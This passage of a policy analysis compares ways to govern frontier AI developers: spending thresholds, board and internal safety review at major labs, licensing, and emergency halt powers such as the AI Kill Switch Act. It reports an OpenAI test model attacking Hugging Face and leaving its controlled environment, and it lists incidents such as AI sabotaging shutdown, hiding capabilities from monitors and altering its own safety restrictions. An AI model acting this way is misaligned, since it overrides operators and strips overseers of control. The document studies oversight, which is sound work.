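A developer could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Courts sometimes ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as connected. An artificial split would also be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier. California's law already adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, according to Davis Polk's *California Governor Signs Transparency Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

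This reply works for subsidiaries, but less well if companies with different owners share the research, for example if one generates the training data and another trains the model. A company could also relabel AI research as ordinary engineering. Toner and Fist noted in 2023 that people split up large payments because American banks must report transactions above $10,000. They were warning about compute thresholds, but companies would be similarly tempted to split up their research spending to stay below a spending threshold.

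### Dangerous models behind the frontier

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls general developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", mainly because small organisations can build influential and risky models, and it gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It adds that leading AI developers can look small by measures such as headcount, while a threshold based on a company's overall size might cover a large firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording avoids these last two problems because it counts only spending on advanced AI research, but it could still miss small organisations that build risky models.

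Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also want to keep special rules for the largest developers, because society would still need to understand the most advanced systems.

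A register of models would deal better with a small developer that sells a powerful model. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and disclose, in confidence, how they trained and tested them. Hadfield and two colleagues first suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge and did not claim that models became dangerous at that point. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so even a small foreign developer would need to register to sell to them. But these penalties would not affect a developer that keeps its model in-house, because the model would have no buyers. A spending threshold could cover that developer if the developer were large enough.

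### Regulators' limited competence

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the shortage of expertise in government favors their approach, because officials who are not AI specialists can follow a few large companies more easily than a stream of changing models. A high threshold also keeps officials from spreading their attention too thinly. This helps them decide whom to regulate, but judging whether a company's security, research practices and management are safe may require more expertise than checking one model against a list.

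Several commenters on a draft of the California report doubted that the state had the necessary technical knowledge, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed. Government would still have to develop much of what the framework depended on, including ways to measure risk, definitions of thresholds and institutions to carry out assessments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, still lists which companies to cover among the choices facing the state. The report's advisers included Ball, who is now at OpenAI.

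One proposed remedy is a self-regulatory organisation like those in American finance. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes a plan in which the industry would fund the body, which could then pay more than government salaries, and AI companies would lend it research and safety staff to help write audit rules. The danger is that the companies would control their own regulator. The plan's defence is that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would make this influence visible, but staff who help write rules for their own employers would still have a conflict of interest.

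### The case for regulating uses

Some critics would regulate what people do with AI rather than models or companies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small system in a sensitive field may do more harm than a large model confined to a laboratory. Biased decisions and unreliable answers, for instance, do not require a frontier model. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to a later post by Ball, objects to treating AI as a single thing. It describes AI as a system of layers that respond differently to different interventions, and warns that ignoring the layers lets any risk justify sweeping oversight.

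Ball and Ramakrishnan had already argued that rules on use can burden far more people. They point to a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions, including hiring. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the ad. They also argue that users cannot be responsible for a danger they cannot detect, such as a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

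The two sides are partly concerned with different harms. A rule on hiring can address discrimination by an employer's software, but it cannot stop a spy from stealing a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some regulation of how AI is used, and their proposal excludes specialised systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, generally prefers existing industry-specific laws. Yet Lorica considers one rule on AI companies' internal work practical in principle: a developer must evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one. Lorica sees the difficulty as who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model was safe enough for that work.

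## The view that boards and internal review should decide

Lorica asked who would decide that an internal model is safe enough to help build the next one. At present, the developer decides. Supporters of corporate governance want this to continue, and would use the law mainly to make the decision-makers more independent and better informed.

### The case for deciding inside the company

A developer learns about a model's dangers before anyone else can. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI ran internal evaluations of Astra, an unreleased model, and could not rule out that it had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's definition of "critical" includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A regulator would have had to get this finding from OpenAI and then find staff who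 could interpret it.

Companies can also act faster than regulators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. If OpenAI's monitoring now detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No licensing authority could act that quickly. However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring this far only after its models had attacked Hugging Face, and until then it had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

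Fixed rules can also preserve poor practice. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It dropped this method as flawed in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and switched to assessing each safeguard more thoroughly. A law that prescribed the old method would have kept it in use.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that government regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough, since developers adjust their models almost weekly. Ball proposes that private bodies authorised by government, rather than the companies themselves, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The argument about speed supports flexible outside rules at least as well as it supports internal control.

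Boards also have the advantage of needing less proof. Directors can stop a project because they are uneasy about it, and courts will rarely second-guess them, whereas the European Commission needs an evaluation to rely on before it can do so.

### How a decision moves through the company

Many large companies organise risk control in "three lines of defence", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors promoted in 2013. The first line is the managers who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who set methods and challenge the managers. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and report to the board so that the chief executive cannot suppress their findings. The Code of Practice allocates roles in much the same way.

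At OpenAI, staff test a model and write reports on its capabilities and planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

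The advisory group has little independence. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it, because the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI does document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, relies on the same procedure. The framework adds that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

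Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below. The board and the Trust therefore usually learn of the decision after management has made it.

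One exception is that both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to proceed with a model relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the officer may not be very independent. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, who took over from another co-founder.

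Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework left these decisions to internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence and one for Google's trust and compliance. When a model reached a warning threshold, these councils were to review and approve a response plan, which could include pausing deployment or further development. The framework gave no role to outside trustees or a special board committee.

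Internal audit is the least developed part of these procedures. OpenAI provides for legal and compliance reviews, but neither of its frameworks gives internal auditors a role in safety decisions. Anthropic reviews its own compliance regularly and commissions an outside review about once a year. The outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not judge whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, it must also go to a member of the board.

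### Public benefit corporations and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter, but they have wide discretion in how they do so. A director who votes to delay a profitable model therefore has a good defence against shareholders who object. The public cannot sue to force a delay, because only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those shareholders must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

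Anthropic has added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its directors. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. It said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. In October the Trust added the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs.

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing the same month. Fortune reported from the filing that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything other than the Trust's choice of directors. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

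Ordinary investors therefore cannot vote to overturn or impose a halt. The founders can settle most other shareholder votes, such as those on mergers, but their share does not let them replace the directors the Trust elects.

### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began with little independence. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its leaders included Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to examine, and it could only make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). In September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. By February 2025 the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

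State officials then made this power harder to remove. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and it needed to restructure so that it could raise money more easily. American attorneys general supervise charities, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed in October 2025 not to object to the restructuring, on conditions set out in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

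- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require measures against a risk, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
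- OpenAI must tell the California attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

The California memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's safety and security actions in developing and deploying models. That right could support an order to stop training, although the conditions expressly mention only a halt to releases. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

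Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw the mission-only duty and the committee's power to halt deployments as its two silver linings, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the two boards gives his doubt some support, since the conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the business's board.

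In all three companies the chief executive can stop a project at any time. The table shows who could stop one against the chief executive's wishes.

| Company | Who normally decides | Who could order a halt over management's objection | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person | The nonprofit's safety committee, expressly for releases; the board of the business | The nonprofit's board |
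| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Trust only by refusing a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' risks | The Trust elects most directors |
| Google DeepMind | Executives and internal councils | The chief executive and board of Alphabet, its parent company | Alphabet's shareholders; in 2025 its two founders held just over half the votes |

### Directors' duty to oversee critical risks

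Delaware law also requires directors to pay attention to certain risks. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them about compliance. The state's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach this duty if they have no such system or consciously ignore the one they have.

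For two decades shareholders almost never won with this argument. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it more credible. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company. Its board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and did not require managers to report problems to it. The directors pointed out that the company had to follow food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed, saying this did not mean the board itself had overseen a risk that was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

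In 2021 another Delaware court let a similar suit proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the court found it plausible that directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience. In 2023 a case against a McDonald's executive extended the duty of oversight to senior officers, so that duty could apply to someone like the Responsible Scaling Officer.

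A frontier developer's directors would struggle to deny that the safety of its models is critical to the business. But a suit claiming that they failed to oversee it would probably fail unless they had neglected the subject almost completely, because shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. OpenAI and Anthropic already have the committees, reports and briefings that Blue Bell lacked. Courts are also reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to business risks that a company may lawfully take. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had breached this duty by missing signs of a collapse in the mortgage market. A board might therefore meet its duty if it carefully discussed a small chance of catastrophe and accepted it, even if the public considered that decision reckless.

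The procedure is difficult too. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company, not to the people harmed by it. Shareholders must first show that the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue, usually before they can demand evidence from the defendants. They may inspect some company records beforehand, but in 2025 Delaware largely limited this right to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

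Safety regulation could strengthen directors' duty of oversight. Directors can misjudge a lawful risk without being liable, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. Once a statute requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, a board that ignores reports of violations is much more exposed to liability. Article 55 of the AI Act could therefore influence an American board even if the Commission never fined the company.

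### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The investors had no vote. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

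The board had not tried to stop a model, so its dismissal of the chief executive did not directly test a safety decision. It also explained itself so poorly that even sympathetic employees had little basis for defending it. Directors who could point to a failed safety test might keep more of the staff's support. Even so, the legal right to dismiss the chief executive gave the board little power once the staff could move to an investor with enough computers to continue the work.

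Investors can also exert pressure without votes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects Anthropic's planned listing to put increasing pressure on its governance. The company began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November. The Trust and the founders' share prevent a hostile takeover, but Anthropic still has to raise money for computing power and pay its staff, and a long pause could make both harder.

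### Dependence on management

Part-time directors and trustees get most of their information from management. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left OpenAI's board in 2023, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI assigned its safety committee to oversee the company's review. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Toner wanted outsiders to be able to see more of how AI companies use their own models internally.

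Anthropic has taken some precautions against this problem. The Trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also ends with a commentary by the trustees. But the reviewers start from a report that management wrote, and the trustees must know enough to suspect something is missing from it.

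Management also decides how to organise the people who check its work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for these areas. Even if that arrangement is an improvement, internal reviewers are less secure than an auditor who answers to the board, because management can reorganise their teams. The problem became more visible in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons they dispute.

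Companies also interpret their own rules. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not established that Astra had reached this level. It imposed stricter security requirements, paused a significant part of the work and continued the training and evaluations that met the new requirements. That may have been a sensible reading of the framework, and the rules did constrain the company, which accepted costly delays. But nobody outside OpenAI had the power to reject its reading. Boards can also change the rules. In February 2026, Anthropic's board dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause.

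Supporters of corporate governance can reply that regulators would depend on the same information as boards and would usually receive it later. They can also point to OpenAI's safety committee, which began as an advisory body that included the chief executive and within seventeen months could halt a release. This is a good argument for reforming boards but a weaker one for leaving companies alone, because the committee owes much of the security of its current position to two attorneys general.

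### What the law could require of boards

The conditions on OpenAI are a useful model, but the attorneys general had leverage only because OpenAI had been founded as a charity. They could not use the same powers to impose such conditions on Anthropic or Google. A statute could apply similar duties to every frontier developer and correct some of the weaknesses above:

- A board committee on safety would have its own staff and budget, receive test results directly and hire outside evaluators without management's consent.
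- The chief executive could not dismiss the head of risk, or break up that person's team, unless the committee agreed.
- The committee would have to approve the riskiest training runs, internal uses and releases in advance, and record any dissent.
- On these decisions, directors would have to put safety before shareholders' financial interests.
- A public official could go to court if the directors ignored these duties, since shareholders may have no wish to sue over a risk that makes them money.

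These duties would apply even to work that never leads to a product, leave technical judgement with people who know the models, and make it harder for a company to overrule its own experts. But they would not settle how much risk is acceptable, and even an independent, well-informed board might approve a dangerous model because it expected a less careful rival to build one anyway. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to follow its strictest safety recommendations unilaterally. It thinks the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

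## The view that government needs the power to license or stop development

People who want government to have this power begin with the concern that competition discourages developers from pausing on their own. Suppose three developers each think they need two more months to secure a new kind of model. Each would wait if the others did, but a company that waits alone may lose customers, investors and staff while its rivals release the dangerous model anyway. A private agreement to wait would be hard to enforce and could break antitrust law. A legal order that binds all three would remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

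Outsiders also bear much of the risk. Hugging Face had no say in the OpenAI test that ended with an agent breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the government shut down AI systems. Lieu calls such a power "imperative" in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Liability is a weak deterrent for a company weighing a small chance of killing a million people, because the company can lose no more than it is worth.

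For some harms, any remedy after release comes too late. A developer cannot retrieve open weights, a stolen copy of a model, or weapon instructions that a user has already saved. A recall works well enough for a biased hiring tool, so this part of the argument supports a power to stop severe and irreversible harm, but not a power over AI in general.

### Approval before release

Medicines law is the usual model for requiring a licence before release. An American drug company must show the regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market, so uncertainty counts against the company. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a frontier developer judges its own evidence.

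Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill of this kind, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, and that licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations would do the evaluations. They think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the public market, and OpenAI then limited a release at the administration's request.

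An earlier Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful systems. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) puts the fine for non-compliance at $1 million a day or more. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the recommendation could include licensing, and that the bill leaves even nationalisation open.

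### Licences to develop

A licence to release comes after training, and perhaps after months of use inside the company. With a licence to train, the developer would apply before a large training run, and the regulator could refuse or attach conditions on security, testing and when to stop.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed something close to this in a 2023 framework published by Blumenthal's office. Companies developing models like GPT-4 would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also audit the companies.

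A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The decision would be more like granting a banking licence than approving a drug, because the regulator would have to judge the company's security, procedures and past conduct, along with forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would reach further into development. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. A testing centre in the Commerce Department could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what it puts into developing them. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it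 ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

### An emergency order with a time limit

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the most detailed plan for emergency orders, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan would cover developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for these developers' safety frameworks and examine whether the companies meet them. Emergency orders would be for dangers that the standards did not anticipate.

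Such an order could temporarily halt development, internal deployment or release. It could also require particular safeguards or the recall of a model. Only senior officials in offices named by the statute could issue one, after hearing from technical advisers.

Suppose a government examiner finds on Monday that a model in training has tried to copy itself to computers outside the company, and an official orders an immediate halt that day. The order lapses unless the government asks a court to extend it within 72 hours, by Thursday. If the government does ask, the halt continues while the court considers the case on an expedited schedule, up to a fixed limit that ARI leaves legislators to set. The halt could therefore last much longer than 72 hours.

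The court would uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the company could appeal. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which is a lower standard than showing that the conclusion is probably true. Imminence is harder to show. A model that might help someone design a pathogen next year would probably not qualify, even if most people thought the risk too high.

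Another rule in the blueprint could stop work more often. Each developer's framework would have to state when the company will stop developing or deploying a model, and work should halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. This rule requires no imminent harm and has no 72-hour limit. ARI expects it to make emergency orders rare, but it would also let a regulator stop work without meeting the conditions for such an order.

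### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill is narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

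- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

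Three of these require no injury or damage, so a coding agent that disabled a safety check could in principle be enough. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Incidents during structured testing do not count, and the bill covers only companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill would not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Government lawyers might answer that testing under the bill means testing in a controlled environment, which the agent had left, but they would still have to show that OpenAI met the condition about offering the system to others. The department could change that condition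 by rule, since the bill requires it to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

An order under the bill has no expiry date. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. ARI would require the government to go to court to keep an order in force, whereas the Kill Switch Act leaves it to the company to sue.

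Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the government to get a court's approval before blocking a model. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Requiring court approval in advance protects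 a company from a hostile official, but a model that is already attacking other computers could continue while the court decides.

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would give the British government a broader power to turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, Computer Weekly reported.

### After the November elections

None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

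Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 Democratic seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, and expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The bills had already become stronger. In June, a House draft gave no federal agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. By December, three bills would let the government block dangerous models: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft and relies mainly on audits and disclosure. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties.

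President Trump remains the main obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he has called the danger from AI a "hoax". Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill would have to survive a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so by WilmerHale's count Democrats would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

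### Political abuse and secrecy

A government that can stop a model can also threaten to do so to extract favours. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how this could happen under the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models. Officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court while deciding when the company's models may be released.

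The centre, a progressive think tank, nevertheless accepts that the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants the government to disclose any restriction and courts to review it, and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. ARI's plan sets a time limit and involves a court, but does not give Congress a vote. The Kill Switch Act allows an appeal and requires a report to Congress, but it sets no time limit and exempts companies' non-public information from disclosure laws. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because the evidence may include a working cyberattack or a weapon design. A judge could see that evidence in private while the government published the order, its legal basis and its duration.

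Supporters of legislation can reply that presidents already have ways to stop a release, and that a statute would at least add limits. This argument holds only if the limits also cover those existing powers. Otherwise, an official who expected to lose in court under the new law could use export controls instead. The Center for American Progress addresses this problem by asking for the same protections whatever authority the government uses.

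### Large firms and foreign rivals

Licensing is meant to control AI developers, but it can also protect the established ones from competition. A large developer can pay for lawyers and earn money from its existing models while it waits for approval, whereas a new competitor may have nothing else to sell. Members of the U.S. Congress acknowledged this problem in a 2024 Senate bill, which said that new requirements should not bar new entrants. Spending and revenue thresholds exempt small firms, but a challenger would still need a licence just as it began to compete with the leaders. Emergency orders carry less of this risk because a company needs no permission unless something goes wrong.

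House Speaker Mike Johnson objects that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. An American law can solve the problem of rivals only among the companies it binds, and foreign developers could continue. The strength of this objection depends on which power the government uses. Halting one model for a few days would have little effect on the lead, and preventing the model's theft may even protect it. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would erode the lead more the longer they lasted, and would be hard to sustain without a similar commitment from China.

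### Evidence before harm

Regulators may have to decide before anyone can show that a model is dangerous. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that favours licensed private verifiers, argues that developers and testers still cannot tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a requirement for government assessment is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with each release. It also notes that, with roughly five frontier developers, government staff might assess models faster and more independently than a new private industry would.

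Better tests would help, but each proposal also has to settle whether developers may proceed while the evidence is unclear. A developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to emergency orders may continue until the government can justify an order. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government can't do so until an incident has occurred. Licensing is therefore the only one of these powers that can enforce a low tolerance for uncertain risks. However, a regulator without reliable tests may refuse safe models, or approve dangerous ones because the paperwork is in order.

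### Which proposals are still product regulation

A power to stop a model can be much stronger than any power in the AI Act and still be product regulation, depending on what the power applies to.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | On what grounds | Product regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A release | The developer has no approval | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system already offered to others | A covered incident has occurred | Yes |
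| Anthropic's draft | Release or use of a model | A court finds a foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold | Mostly |
| 2023 Senate framework | Development by an unlicensed company | The company does not meet the licence conditions | No |
| ARI's blueprint | Development, in-house use or release | Present or imminent severe harm, or a dispute over safeguards | No |
| SAFE AI Act | In-house use or release, and growth beyond set limits | The model or the company fails the government's requirements | No |

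Requiring approval before release can still influence earlier decisions. A developer that expects a refusal may train a model differently or abandon it, much as drug companies drop medicines they do not expect to get approved. But a developer that profits from using a model internally to write code and run research can postpone the application indefinitely. If approval for release were strict and in-house use were not controlled, the developer would have a reason to keep its most dangerous models inside the company for longer.

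## Does the law cover models used only inside the company?

California's frontier AI law expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The EU AI Act has no such provision, so whether it covers a model that the developer never releases depends on how officials and courts read a few clauses about scope.

The fullest reading of these clauses is Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026). Pistillo thinks the Act covers most internal deployment, but calls the question open. The paper develops an argument that Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) introduced.

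If Pistillo is right, companies that signed the Code of Practice must test their in-house models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate AI research. If not, a model can stay outside EU supervision until its developer releases it, which may not be long. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones. But a model that the company never releases would never come under EU supervision.

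### Clauses that could cover internal use

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which combine a model with the software, tools and permissions that let people use it. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place a system on the market or put it into service, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market.

Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own staff in Paris puts that system into service, and the definition does not treat AI developers differently. A developer that gives its Dublin office an internal coding assistant has therefore arguably put a system into service, even though no customer will see it. The meaning of "in the Union" is less clear for software that runs on American servers.

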